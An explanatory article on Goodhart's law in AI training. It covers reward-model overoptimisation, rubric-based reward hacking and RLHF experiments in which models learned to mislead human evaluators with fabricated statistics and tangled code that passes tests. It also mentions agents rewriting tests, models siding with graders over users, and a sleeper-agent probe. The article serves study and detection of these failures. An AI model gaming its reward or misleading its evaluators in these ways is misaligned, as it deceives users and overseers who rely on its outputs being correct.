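# Goodhart's law in AI systems: how optimising a proxy can reward persuasion over correctness, and how metric gaming is detected

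## What Goodhart's law says and how it applies to AI

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what people chose it to measure once they start optimising it. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who was discussing the money supply. The pattern appears wherever people use a number to guide their decisions, and machine learning consists largely of adjusting models to improve numerical measures.

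Developers of a system that gives advice, for example on tax returns, might train it on how often users accept its recommendations. Acceptance is a sensible measure because people accept good advice more often than bad. But the system can increase acceptance either by being right more often or by sounding right more often.

Suppose an AI system's recommendations are right 70% of the time, and users accept 80% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. Overall acceptance is then 68%. If training raises accuracy to 80%, acceptance rises to 72%. If training instead only makes the wrong recommendations more convincing, so that users accept 60% of them, acceptance rises to 74%. Training on acceptance alone would favour the second change, and no one could tell from the acceptance rate which change had happened.

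In the tax example, the goal is correct advice, and the proxy, the measurable stand-in that the developers train on, is the acceptance rate. Optimisation pressure is how hard they train, search or select for a high proxy score. Divergence is a widening gap between the proxy and some better measure of the goal. Metric gaming is raising the score in ways that do not serve the goal, whether or not anyone intends it. Nobody in the example set out to deceive. The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong recommendations that users take to be right, which rose from 40% to 60%.

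### From monetary policy to a general rule

In the early 1970s, central banks that wanted to control inflation began to set targets for the money supply, which they thought they could manage. The money supply can be defined in several ways, and each country tended to target the measure that had so far moved most steadily with national income, according to the encyclopedia entry *Goodhart's law* (Goodhart, 2025). By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and a property boom and bust could explain some of that, but Goodhart found it remarkable that the breakdown seemed most extreme in the measures the banks had targeted.

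In a paper presented at a conference in Sydney in July 1975, Goodhart wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". The Reserve Bank of Australia lists this paper as the first reference to the law. Goodhart later called the statement a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. The law began as a remark about a tendency, and under some conditions it has little effect.

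*What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) gives an everyday example. Sales of wedding rings predict weddings and, less reliably, births a year or so later. But a government that restricted ring sales to slow population growth would fail, because couples can marry without rings and have children without marrying. The correlation depended on people behaving as they did when nobody was using it to control them.

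The wording most people now quote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from *'Improving ratings'* (1997), an article by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern on the auditing of British universities. Strathern adapted a line Keith Hoskin had published a year earlier and applied it to exam results, arguing that the more students are expected to get an upper-second degree, the less that grade distinguishes between them.

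The American social scientist Donald Campbell described the problem before any of them, in versions that go back to 1969. Campbell's law holds that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the process it is meant to monitor. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) distinguishes Campbell's concern, that people exploit metrics, from Goodhart's, that statistical inference fails when the rules change, and both problems occur in AI.

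### Four ways for a proxy to fail

The best-known classification, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018), distinguishes regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial versions of the law.

In the simplest version of Goodhart's law, the regressional one, selecting for an imperfect proxy also selects for its errors. If a developer generates a hundred answers and keeps the one that a noisy grader scores highest, that score will come partly from the answer's quality and partly from the grader's error. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this as unavoidable with any inexact measure.

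Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the arithmetic. Let the score be quality plus noise, with the two independent and normally distributed (the familiar bell curve). Then

expected quality above average = score above average × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise)),

where Var is the variance, a measure of spread. If quality and noise have equal variance, the fraction is one half. An output that scores 2 above average is therefore expected to be only 1 above average in quality, and the other 1 is luck. With noise of three times the variance, the expected quality would be just 0.5 above average.

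Searching through more outputs widens the gap between score and quality. If quality and noise each have a standard deviation of 1, the top scorer among 10 outputs will on average score about 2.2 and have a quality of about 1.1. Among 1,000 outputs, the figures are about 4.6 and 2.3. Quality keeps rising even as the score increasingly overstates it, so a developer in this situation should still pick the highest-scoring output, but not treat its score as an accurate measure of quality. Gao and colleagues infer that if quality falls while the score rises, well-behaved noise cannot be the only cause.

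A proxy can mislead when its error is correlated with quality. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption that the two are independent and proves that, with normal distributions, raising the proxy still raises quality as long as quality varies more than the error. When the error varies more, that guarantee no longer holds. Suppose the error has twice the standard deviation of quality and a correlation of −0.8 with it, as might happen if an advice system's weakest answers were also its most polished. An output that scores 2 above average on the proxy then has an expected quality about 0.67 below average.

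The other candidate is an error with heavy tails, meaning that huge errors are rare but not vanishingly so. In a wide enough search, the top-scoring output will probably have one of those huge errors rather than be excellent. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) reports that normally distributed errors weaken the link between measure and goal only very slowly, whereas errors that follow a power law can turn the correlation negative. It also constructs a worst case in which the goal falls without limit even though the errors average out to zero. When the goal has heavier tails than the error, optimisation remains useful, according to the summary of this research in *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025). The severity of the problem therefore depends partly on how the errors are distributed, which developers rarely know in advance.

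Extremal failures happen when selection pushes a system into conditions where the old relationship between the proxy and the goal no longer holds. In an AI example from Gao and colleagues, a grading model trained on data in which longer answers are always better keeps rewarding length far past the point where it helps. They had seen trained models produce very long answers when people would have preferred short ones. Manheim and Garrabrant compare this kind of failure to a wind gauge that reads low once the wind exceeds the speeds it was built for.

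In the causal version, a proxy correlates with the goal but doesn't cause it, so the correlation breaks when someone changes the proxy directly. For example, well-informed answers tend to be long, so length correlates with quality, but training a model to write longer answers adds no information. This can happen well within the normal range of lengths, because length was never what made the answers good.

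Adversarial failures require a second party with its own aims. In the standard story, which may not be true, the British authorities in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. Reinforcement learning has a similar structure, with a reward in place of the bounty. The AI equivalent would be a coding agent that earns its reward by rewriting the tests its program was supposed to pass. Gao and colleagues did not expect such failures in their own experiments because they judged their GPT-3-era models too weak, and they warned that their results might not hold for stronger models. Their judgement is weak evidence about current agents, which write and run code on their own.

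Real cases often mix the four.

### Reinforcement learning and reward models

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, a scoring procedure gives it a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make outputs similar to high-scoring ones more likely. This cycle repeats many times. For an arithmetic problem, a short program can compute the reward by comparing the model's answer with the known one, but no such program exists for judging whether a reply was helpful.

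Developers usually get around that with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They typically start with a model already trained to imitate answers written by people. They then show human labellers two answers to the same question and ask which is better. They use many of these comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer a person would prefer. Finally, they train the first model using the reward model's score as the reward.

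*Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the Bradley-Terry model as the common choice for turning the comparisons into scores. It gives each answer a score *r* and sets the probability that a labeller prefers answer A to answer B at 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. If A's score is 1 point higher, it is about 73%, and if A's score is 2 points higher, about 88%. Training the reward model means finding scores that fit the labellers' choices. The formula has no separate term for truth, so an answer's correctness affects its score only as far as it affected what labellers preferred.

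Human comparisons are expensive, but a reward model can score millions of outputs without further human input. This makes RLHF practical, but it also allows a great deal of optimisation pressure on an imperfect proxy. *Take Goodhart Seriously* describes how, in general, this pressure concentrates the likely results more and more in the region where the measured objective is high as training goes on, whether or not the true objective is also high there.

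The reward can differ from the goal because the reward model predicts the labellers' preferences badly, or because the labellers themselves prefer the wrong thing. *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, a lecture that accompanies a textbook on RLHF, therefore calls a reward model's accuracy "a proxy for a proxy". Gao and colleagues measured only the first problem, and found that real quality rises for a while and then falls as the score keeps climbing. For the second, they pointed to an older experiment in which a robotic hand, trained on human feedback, learned to *appear* to grasp a ball. A perfect reward model would not have helped, because it would have predicted the viewers' mistaken approval.

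Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives two examples from language models: long, confident-sounding answers that score well without being more helpful, and repeated snippets of rare text that raise the score through some quirk of the reward model. Lambert distinguishes this over-optimisation from overfitting, where a model memorises its training examples and does worse on new ones. An over-optimised model does get better at earning the reward, even on new examples, but the reward is a flawed measure of what its designers wanted. Gao and colleagues prefer to call overfitting a special case of Goodhart's law, with the score on a finite sample as the proxy. The difference is partly one of labels, but it matters for testing. New questions will reveal that a model has memorised the old ones, but they won't reveal a flawed grader if the same grader marks the new answers.

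### Objective and subjective measures

Developers need an objective measure to catch that second kind of failure. An objective measure checks an outcome against a fact or a test, such as an answer key or hidden tests that a program must pass. A subjective measure is a judgement about the output, such as a user's rating, a reader's confidence, an AI judge's score or a system's score for itself. In the tax example, users' acceptance of the recommendations is a subjective measure, but an expert can check whether the recommendations comply with tax law. Some quantities need both kinds of measure. Calibration, for example, compares a system's stated confidence in its statements with how often they turn out to be right.

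Subjective measures are often the right ones. If the goal is a poem that people enjoy, it is hard to improve on asking them whether they enjoyed it. But when a judgement is used as a proxy for a fact that the judge cannot easily check, an output can get a high rating without being correct.

Objective measures are also proxies. Answer keys contain mistakes. A set of tests covers only some of what a program should do, and a program can pass by storing the expected outputs instead of computing them. Campbell describes a similar problem in a Texarkana school experiment, where contractors who were paid according to struggling pupils' gains in test scores taught them the answers to questions on the final test. The marking may have been accurate, but the scores no longer measured what the children knew.

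People are also tempted to measure whatever is easy to count. Manheim notes that counting the lines of code a programmer writes is easier than measuring how well the code performs. Manheim also raises a problem that Goodhart and Campbell did not address, which is that the goal itself may be unclear or contradictory. Helpfulness is an example from AI. Users may want a chatbot to be accurate, encouraging and brief, but when an accurate answer is long and discouraging, no single score can determine what the chatbot should have done.

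An objective measure is prone to different errors from human ratings. Polished prose may persuade a reader to rate an answer highly, but it doesn't change whether the answer matches an answer key. A rise in ratings without a rise in correct answers is therefore a warning sign, visible only when the two measures are compared. This comparison is one example of a Goodhart control. The literature has no established term, so this is a descriptive label for any check or limit that developers build into training or selection to reveal or restrain divergence between the proxy and the goal. Other examples are a held-out test, which developers keep out of both training and selection, and a cap on how far training may move a model from its starting point.

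## Reward models: when the score rises and quality falls

Researchers who trained language models against reward models had often seen the output get worse while the score kept rising. Measuring the effect carefully would have taken a vast number of human judgements, so in 2022 Gao and colleagues at OpenAI replaced the human labellers with a reward model of 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They treated this "gold" reward model's scores as the truth and used them to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as the preferred one.

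They used these comparisons to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Then they optimised a version of GPT-3 against each proxy and recorded both scores throughout. Researchers call the model being trained the policy.

Gold scores cost almost nothing, so the experimenters could track quality, as the gold model defined it, throughout. The set-up leaves out the mistakes that human evaluators make. The gold and proxy models also had the same architecture, and Gao and colleagues warned that the results might not carry over to people because of correlations between reward models.

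The experiments optimised the proxy score in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n answers to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest proxy score, which leaves the policy unchanged. The other method was reinforcement learning, which changes the policy.

### The two curves

To put pressure on a common scale, Gao and colleagues used the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the optimised policy has moved from the one they started with. For each answer the new policy gives, take the logarithm of its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, then average over the new policy's answers. Two identical policies have a KL divergence of 0. A policy that drops half of its possible answers, by probability, and doubles the probability of the rest has moved by log 2, or about 0.69. (Logarithms here are natural ones.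 Despite the name, KL divergence compares two policies, not a proxy and its goal.)

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence. The gain in gold score over the starting policy then followed

best-of-n: gain = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(a − b·log d)

where a and b are constants fitted to the data. Roughly, a sets how fast quality rises at first and b how quickly the damage builds up.

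With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.2, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = 2.5 and returns to zero gain at d = 5. For this method the KL divergence depends only on the number of samples, KL = log n − (n − 1)/n, so each point on the curve corresponds to a number of answers:

| Answers sampled (n) | KL | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.9 | 1.18 |
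| 1,400 | 6.2 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.2 | 1.16 |
| 200 billion | 25.0 | 5.0 | 0 |

Ten samples give 72% of the greatest possible gain. Going from 1,400 samples to 60,000 takes about 43 times as much computing and makes the answers slightly worse. To lose the whole gain, a developer would have to sample 200 billion answers to every prompt. Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

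Reinforcement learning has no such built-in limit. Each update starts from the policy the last one produced, and without a penalty the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps. On the fitted curve, the gain returns to zero at e (about 2.7) times the d at which it peaked. A run that peaked after 1,000 steps would therefore have lost all its gain by about step 2,700. The formula can't hold very close to the start, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

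Reinforcement learning also needed far more KL than the other method, both to improve the answers and to make them worse. When plotted against the proxy score, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak gold score.

Larger proxy reward models had steadily smaller values of b for both best-of-n and reinforcement learning, so quality peaked later and higher. Training the proxies on more comparisons also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 they did little better than chance. Four times as much data improved the gold score substantially, but going over the same data four times had no effect on it. Policy size made surprisingly little difference. The 6-billion-parameter policy had less to gain than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL.

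Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one from a simple model in which answer quality follows a normal distribution. A KL budget of K allows a choice among roughly e^K answers, the best of which lies about √(2K) standard deviations above average. But M comparisons provide information about at most 2M answers, which sets a second limit that grows with √log M. The lower limit determines the gain, so a developer should increase the KL budget with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

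Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, varying the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. The peak gold score followed √log M closely, though log M fitted about as well for the smallest proxy. If the gain grew exactly as √log M, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only about 40%. They selected and reweighted answers from a fixed policy rather than training one, so the rule still needs testing in reinforcement learning.

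### Why the true reward turns down

The fitted curves describe the fall in quality but don't explain it. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives a geometric explanation for small artificial worlds with a limited number of situations and actions.

In such a world, the reward a policy earns can be worked out from a list of how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. If the entries serve as coordinates, each policy is a point. The points for all possible policies form a solid with flat faces, and its corners are policies that always act the same way in the same situation. A reward function is a direction in this space, and a policy earns more the further it lies in that direction. The angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's direction therefore measures how much the two disagree.

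On an imaginary map, the true reward increases to the east and the proxy increases roughly to the north-east, in a direction that goes 0.6 units east and 0.8 north for each unit travelled. Training moves straight in the proxy's direction, and after one unit the proxy has risen by 1 and the true reward by 0.6. Training then reaches a boundary that no policy can cross, which runs roughly north-west. The proxy can now rise further only through movement along the boundary, where each unit goes 0.6 units west and 0.8 north. One unit of this movement adds 0.28 to the proxy and subtracts 0.6 from the true reward. The proxy is then at 1.28, its highest value yet, and the true reward is back where it began.

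Each new wall the path hits turns it further from the proxy's direction, so the risk grows with optimisation pressure. If the proxy and the true reward point in almost the same direction, the path can turn a long way before the true reward starts to fall.

Karwowski and colleagues ran experiments in grid mazes, randomly generated worlds and branching trees. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. They drew the true rewards at random and made the proxies by blending them with other random rewards, so the figure doesn't estimate how often a carefully designed reward fails. The results show that the rise and fall can occur without language models or human feedback, though it often doesn't.

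The geometry leads to a stopping rule. A developer estimates θ, the largest angle by which the proxy might differ from the true reward, and scales the proxy so that it gains 1 per unit of travel in its own direction. Training should stop as soon as the proxy's gain per unit of travel is about to fall below sin θ. On the map, the angle is about 53 degrees, so the threshold is 0.8. Sliding along the wall gains only 0.28 per unit, so training should stop at the wall and keep the 0.6. If the developer knew that the proxy was off by at most 10 degrees, the threshold would be 0.17 and training could safely continue, because every true reward within 10 degrees of the proxy still rises along that wall.

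In the experiments the rule prevented the fall every time, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of world. The loss was smaller when θ was small. The rule is deliberately pessimistic, and stops when any true reward within the angle would start to fall, even though most of the others would still be rising. The guarantee no longer holds if the estimate of θ is too low. Calculating how often a policy takes each action in each situation also takes a lot of computation in large worlds.

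### Harmful and merely wasteful optimisation

With independent, normally distributed errors, more optimisation at worst wastes computing. If quality and error vary equally, sampling a million answers instead of 1,000 takes a thousand times as much computing but still raises the expected quality of the chosen answer by about 1.1 standard deviations.

The proof in Aouad and colleagues covers a more general case in which optimisation is harmless. Their idealised proxy scores each answer at its expected quality given the available comparisons. If the comparisons contain no information about an answer, it gets the average score. However hard a developer optimises this proxy, the average score of the chosen answers equals their average quality, and the gain levels off once the information in the comparisons runs out. Quality falls only if a reward model gives some answers high scores that its data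 don't support. This fits with Gao and colleagues, who attributed the fall mainly to extremal failures.

Heavy-tailed errors can also destroy the gain, even when they are unrelated to quality. Suppose a reward model scores answers perfectly, except that one in 1,000 contains a quirk of wording that earns an enormous bonus of unpredictable size. With 10 samples, the quirk will probably not appear, and the chosen answer has an expected quality about 1.5 standard deviations above average. With 100 samples, the figure is 2.3. With 1,000, there is a 63% chance that at least one answer contains the quirk and is chosen because of it, which lowers the expected quality to 1.2. With 10,000, an answer with the quirk is chosen almost every time, and the chosen answer is on average no better than one picked at random.

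In this example, the score rises sharply and the gain in quality disappears, but quality doesn't fall below its starting level. It would do so only if the features that raise the score also made answers worse, as happens when errors are negatively correlated or on a map where the wall extends further west. These cases are hard to tell apart in practice because a rising proxy score looks much the same in all of them.

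### Limits on optimisation

Many developers therefore limit how far training can move a policy. In RLHF, they usually do this by subtracting a penalty from the reward, and the penalty grows with the KL divergence from the starting policy. Aouad and colleagues describe a limit of this kind as the "consensus recipe" in the field.

One reason to limit optimisation is that stopping early may sacrifice little. In the worked example, stopping at 100 samples instead of 1,400 gives up only 6% of the maximum gain, whereas the fitted curves set no limit on the loss past the peak. A better-designed proxy can't remove the risk entirely. Karwowski and colleagues cite a proof by Skalse and others that, whatever the environment and the true reward, no non-trivial proxy is guaranteed to be unhackable.

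However, no single KL value works as a limit, because the peak moves with the size of the reward model, the amount of data and the method of optimisation. Gao and colleagues cautioned that KL is a poor way to compare methods, since a policy can change a great deal without affecting the reward, while a small, targeted change can alter its behaviour substantially. Heavy-tailed errors in the reward make this worse. Suppose one answer in a million mistakenly earns a score of 10,000. A policy that learns to give such answers once in a thousand times raises its average score by about 10. Its KL divergence from the starting policy is only about 0.006, compared with 0.19 for picking the better of two samples, so a KL limit would barely restrict the change.

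The KL penalty did not improve the trade-off in Gao and colleagues' experiments. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping early. They suspected, however, that this result was sensitive to their settings. The 10% to 44% loss in Karwowski and colleagues' worlds is another reason not to stop by a worst-case rule, at least where a moderate fall in quality would do little harm.

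Developers can also improve the proxy instead of restraining the policy. One method is to train several reward models and combine their scores cautiously, for instance by using the lowest. In that case, an answer that exploits a quirk of one model gains nothing unless the others share it. *RubricArmor* (2026) lists such ensembles among the common defences, and Aouad and colleagues cite them as a way to soften over-optimisation. According to the title of one paper they cite, reward model ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Models trained on the same comparisons are likely to share some errors, which averaging or taking the minimum can't remove.

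Another option is to collect new human comparisons during training and replace the reward model. By Gao and colleagues' formula, replacing it k times adds b·d·log k to the gain, on the untested assumption that a and b stay the same each time. Replacing the model would reduce the damage from extremal failures but would not affect the ordinary selection of noise.

These results suggest that it is better to stop optimising when a separate measure of quality stops improving than at a fixed distance. That measure must be better than the proxy, and developers lack one in fields without answer keys.

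### Rubrics in place of a single score

Many developers now use rubrics for such fields. A rubric is a checklist written for one prompt, with a weight for each item. An AI judge, called the verifier, decides which items an answer satisfies, and the reward is the weighted share of items satisfied. A checklist is easier to inspect than a reward model's single number, but it is still a proxy for quality.

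In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) repeated the proxy-and-gold comparison with rubrics on medical and scientific questions. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with either a weak verifier (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three frontier models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, replaced the gold model and marked the same answers against the same rubrics.

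With the weak verifier, the training reward rose sharply while the panel's score improved much less and then levelled off. Every 25 steps, the experimenters calculated the share of the policy's newly credited checklist items that all three panel models rejected. This share climbed from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the strong verifier, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern under the weak verifier, which agrees with the 2022 finding that policy size matters little.

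The verifiers made three kinds of mistake. They gave credit when an answer met only part of a compound requirement, when it implied something it should have stated, or when it was on the right topic but made a different point. The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions of each kind were nearly the same for both.

The panel is expensive to run, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a warning sign in the policy. They put the rubric into the policy's instructions, sampled answers, and calculated how much less probable the same answers were without the rubric. This gap narrows as the policy learns to answer as if it had been given the rubric. Under the weak verifier, the gap stopped narrowing within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked. The training reward was still at or near its highest at the end of the run.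 A developer could therefore stop training early when the gap stops narrowing.

Neither the panel's marks nor this signal can reveal a flaw in the rubric. To look for one, Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel models to compare answers from before and after training, with and without the rubric. On medical questions, the panel models with the rubric preferred the answers of the model trained with the strong verifier on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model had gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

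A likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should contain, and less than 9% to checking whether claims were true or penalising content that should be left out. A rubric's author can list the facts that belong in an answer much more easily than all the ways it might mislead. As training went on, answers grew longer and made more claims, including more false ones. This evidence is only correlational, and reweighting the rubrics would test the cause better.

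On HealthBench, an outside medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak verifier peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the model trained with the strong verifier kept improving until the end. But HealthBench also uses rubrics, and about three quarters of their weight rewards the presence of something, so the second model's rising score may partly reflect the same flaw. The judges who worked without rubrics were also AI models, so neither comparison establishes how good the answers were.

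Adding up rubric points can also give a worse answer the higher score, according to *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026). If the right dose of a drug is worth 3 points and six easy items are worth 1 each, an answer with the wrong dose and all the easy items scores 6 out of 9, while one with the right dose and two easy items scores 5. An alternative is to group items and give credit for a group only if the answer satisfies every item in it.

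*Rubric Dropout* (2026) instead leaves out a random part of the rubric at each training step, so that the policy does not train on a fixed checklist. It measures the share of items that the training judge accepts but a stronger judge from another model family rejects. *RubricArmor* proposes repairing defective rubrics before training starts. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) plants known biases in a judge so that experimenters can study such remedies under controlled conditions and see when a policy begins to exploit the biases.

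### Which behaviours training spreads

The KL divergence measures how far a policy has moved, but not which behaviours have become more common. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, with co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a framework meant to fill that gap. The framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, describes quantitatively which pressures in reinforcement learning make a model's trait more or less common. Its developers have tested it on several training set-ups and models.

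Training reinforces whatever accompanies a high reward, whether or not it helped to earn it. A trick that works in only one kind of task gets reinforced only there, but working out what the grader will accept could earn a high reward in every task. The framework therefore predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward for its own sake. The blog post *Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to reach a similar hypothesis, that enough variety in the tasks makes reward-seeking reasoning dominant by the end of training even if it is very rare at the start.

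If that is right, a developer can't prevent metric gaming just by adding more kinds of task, each with its own imperfect grader. Variety makes tricks that fool only one grader less useful, but it may favour a general trick that works across many of them.

Evidence from trained models is mixed. In July 2026, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported an experiment on versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of reinforcement learning. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers another, and the later versions sided more with the grader. In December, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) described an attempt to replicate this on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after such training, and reported no effect. This was one person's course project on one model, so it does little to undermine the o3 result,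 but it suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always produce reward-seeking.

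## Human approval without correctness: the RLHF experiments

Gao and colleagues used a reward model in place of human judges, so their curves couldn't show whether training also makes wrong answers more convincing to people. A policy might learn quirks that raise its reward model score but that any reader would spot at once. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the first direct test with human evaluators. They trained two small language models with RLHF and paid people to judge outputs from before and after training. The evaluators approved the trained models' outputs more often, although those outputs were correct no more often than before.

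"Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" uses the term "unintended sophistry" for a model becoming better at convincing people that it is right when it is wrong, even though its developers didn't intend this. Earlier experiments had produced misleading models on purpose, for example by instructing a model to deceive or training it to write flawed code when a trigger appeared. They did not show whether ordinary training would have the same effect.

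### Three rewards and two tasks

Wen and colleagues distinguish three rewards. The true reward is 1 if an output is correct and 0 if it isn't. The human reward is 1 if a person with limited time judges the output to be correct. The training algorithm uses only the training reward, which is an automatic substitute for that person's judgment.

A policy that exploits the training reward doesn't necessarily fool people. In an older case, a summarising model trained to maximise ROUGE, an automatic score, wrote summaries that people could barely read. A trick raises human approval only if it also works on people who played no part in the training run.

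The reading task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The model had to choose between the correct answer and the most tempting of the three wrong ones, and argue for its choice. Groups of three to five people with no time limit had already determined which answers were correct. The programming task used APPS, a set of algorithmic problems with an average of 34 tests each, and a program counted as correct only if it passed them all.

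The experiments used Llama-2-7B for reading and Deepseek-Coder-7B for programming, each with about 7 billion parameters. For reading, the experimenters tried two reward models. A task-specific one predicted how people would judge an answer and its argument, while a general one predicted which reply users would prefer on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare replies from two models.

There weren't enough human judgements to train a reward model for the programming task. In a pilot study, evaluators had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the training reward was 1 if a program passed the two easiest APPS tests for its problem. This crude rule correlated with the evaluators' verdicts (0.59) almost as strongly as the verdicts of different evaluators correlated with each other (0.63). True correctness correlated with the verdicts at only 0.49.

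Wen and colleagues hired 45 people to judge the reading answers and 20 to judge the programs, then dropped those who did poorly or were careless in a practice round. The 35 who remained on the reading task were mostly teachers, writers, editors or students. They could read the passage and had three minutes per question. The ten who remained on the programming task were students of computer science or electronic engineering. They had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. The evaluators judged 250 questions from each task without knowing which version of the model had produced an output.

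### What the evaluators accepted

| Task and training reward | Change in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. With the general reward model, Wen and colleagues measured a fall of 1.8 points.

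The error rate counts every mistaken verdict, including rejections of correct outputs. The false acceptance rate, which the researchers call the human false positive rate, covers only wrong outputs. They calculated it on questions that both versions of the model had got wrong, so the increase can't be due to the trained model failing on a different, more confusing set of questions. Their sampling method implies that each of these rates is based on about 100 questions.

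After the language model was trained with the task-specific reward model, evaluators made the wrong yes-or-no judgement 58.5% of the time, a higher error rate than the 50% expected from random guessing.

With the general reward model, evaluators approved 9.4 more outputs in every 100, and the reported changes in correctness and error rate imply that about 9.3 of those were wrong. If correctness in programming stayed exactly level, nearly all of the additional approvals there also went to wrong programs. If correctness also stayed level for the task-specific reading model, evaluators accepted about 11 more wrong answers and about 5 fewer right ones in every 100 answers.

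Error rates rose for 71% of the evaluators with the task-specific reading reward, 76% with the general one and 90% in programming, so the result did not come from a few gullible people. The evaluators also put at least as much effort into checking the trained model's work. In reading, they used the full three minutes for both versions. In programming, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

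As a control, Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for correctness instead. Correctness rose, but approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false acceptance rate increased much less. In the reading task, this reward depended only on the choice of answer, so the arguments remained unconvincing and evaluators often said they were unsure. A developer who relied on approval would therefore have chosen the RLHF models, whose correctness hadn't improved.

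Evaluators also gave their confidence in each verdict, but those figures are hard to interpret because the payments didn't follow a proper scoring rule, under which people earn the most on average by stating their real confidence. In the programming task, a verdict given with 100% confidence earned $9 if right and $1 if wrong. At 75% confidence it earned $4 or $2, and "unsure" earned $2. Someone who thought a program had a 60% chance of being correct would earn $5.80 on average by claiming to be certain, $3.20 by claiming 75% confidence and $2 by answering "unsure". Wen and colleagues chose the scheme to discourage "unsure" verdicts and warn against reading the confidence figures as probabilities. The scheme may have raised acceptance overall, but it was the same for both versions of each model, so it doesn't explain the difference between them.

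### How the models became more convincing

Both versions of the reading model invented evidence, but the evaluators found the trained model's inventions more convincing. When asked what redirecting funds to open-access journals would do, both versions chose the same wrong answer. The original model defended it with a loose argument about publishers' savings, while the trained model added fabricated statistics presented as quotations. An evaluator agreed with the trained model because of the "statement and statistics".

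The trained model also picked out real fragments of the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer. Its arguments were more consistent, whereas the original model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which revealed its mistake. The trained model's fallacies were also harder to notice.

The trained programming model often wrote wrong programs that passed all three to five tests an evaluator wrote, while the original model's wrong programs typically failed the first test. In one case, the original model's program passed 58.1% of the full APPS test set and the trained model's passed only 32.6%. The evaluator found the mistake in the original model's program by reading it, because its structure was clear. The trained model's logic was so tangled that the evaluator resorted to writing three tests, all of which the program passed.

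After training, the model's wrong programs had fewer helper functions, more complex control flow, and fewer of the obvious errors that evaluators looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list. The reward depended only on passing two easy tests, so it did not directly favour obscure code. Code that passes those tests without solving the problem may just tend to be messy.

### A probe that failed

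If people can't spot wrong outputs, a developer might look for signs of them inside the model. A probe is a simple classifier that takes a model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text, as input. Researchers at Anthropic had built one that worked almost perfectly on a "sleeper agent", a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs whenever a trigger appeared.

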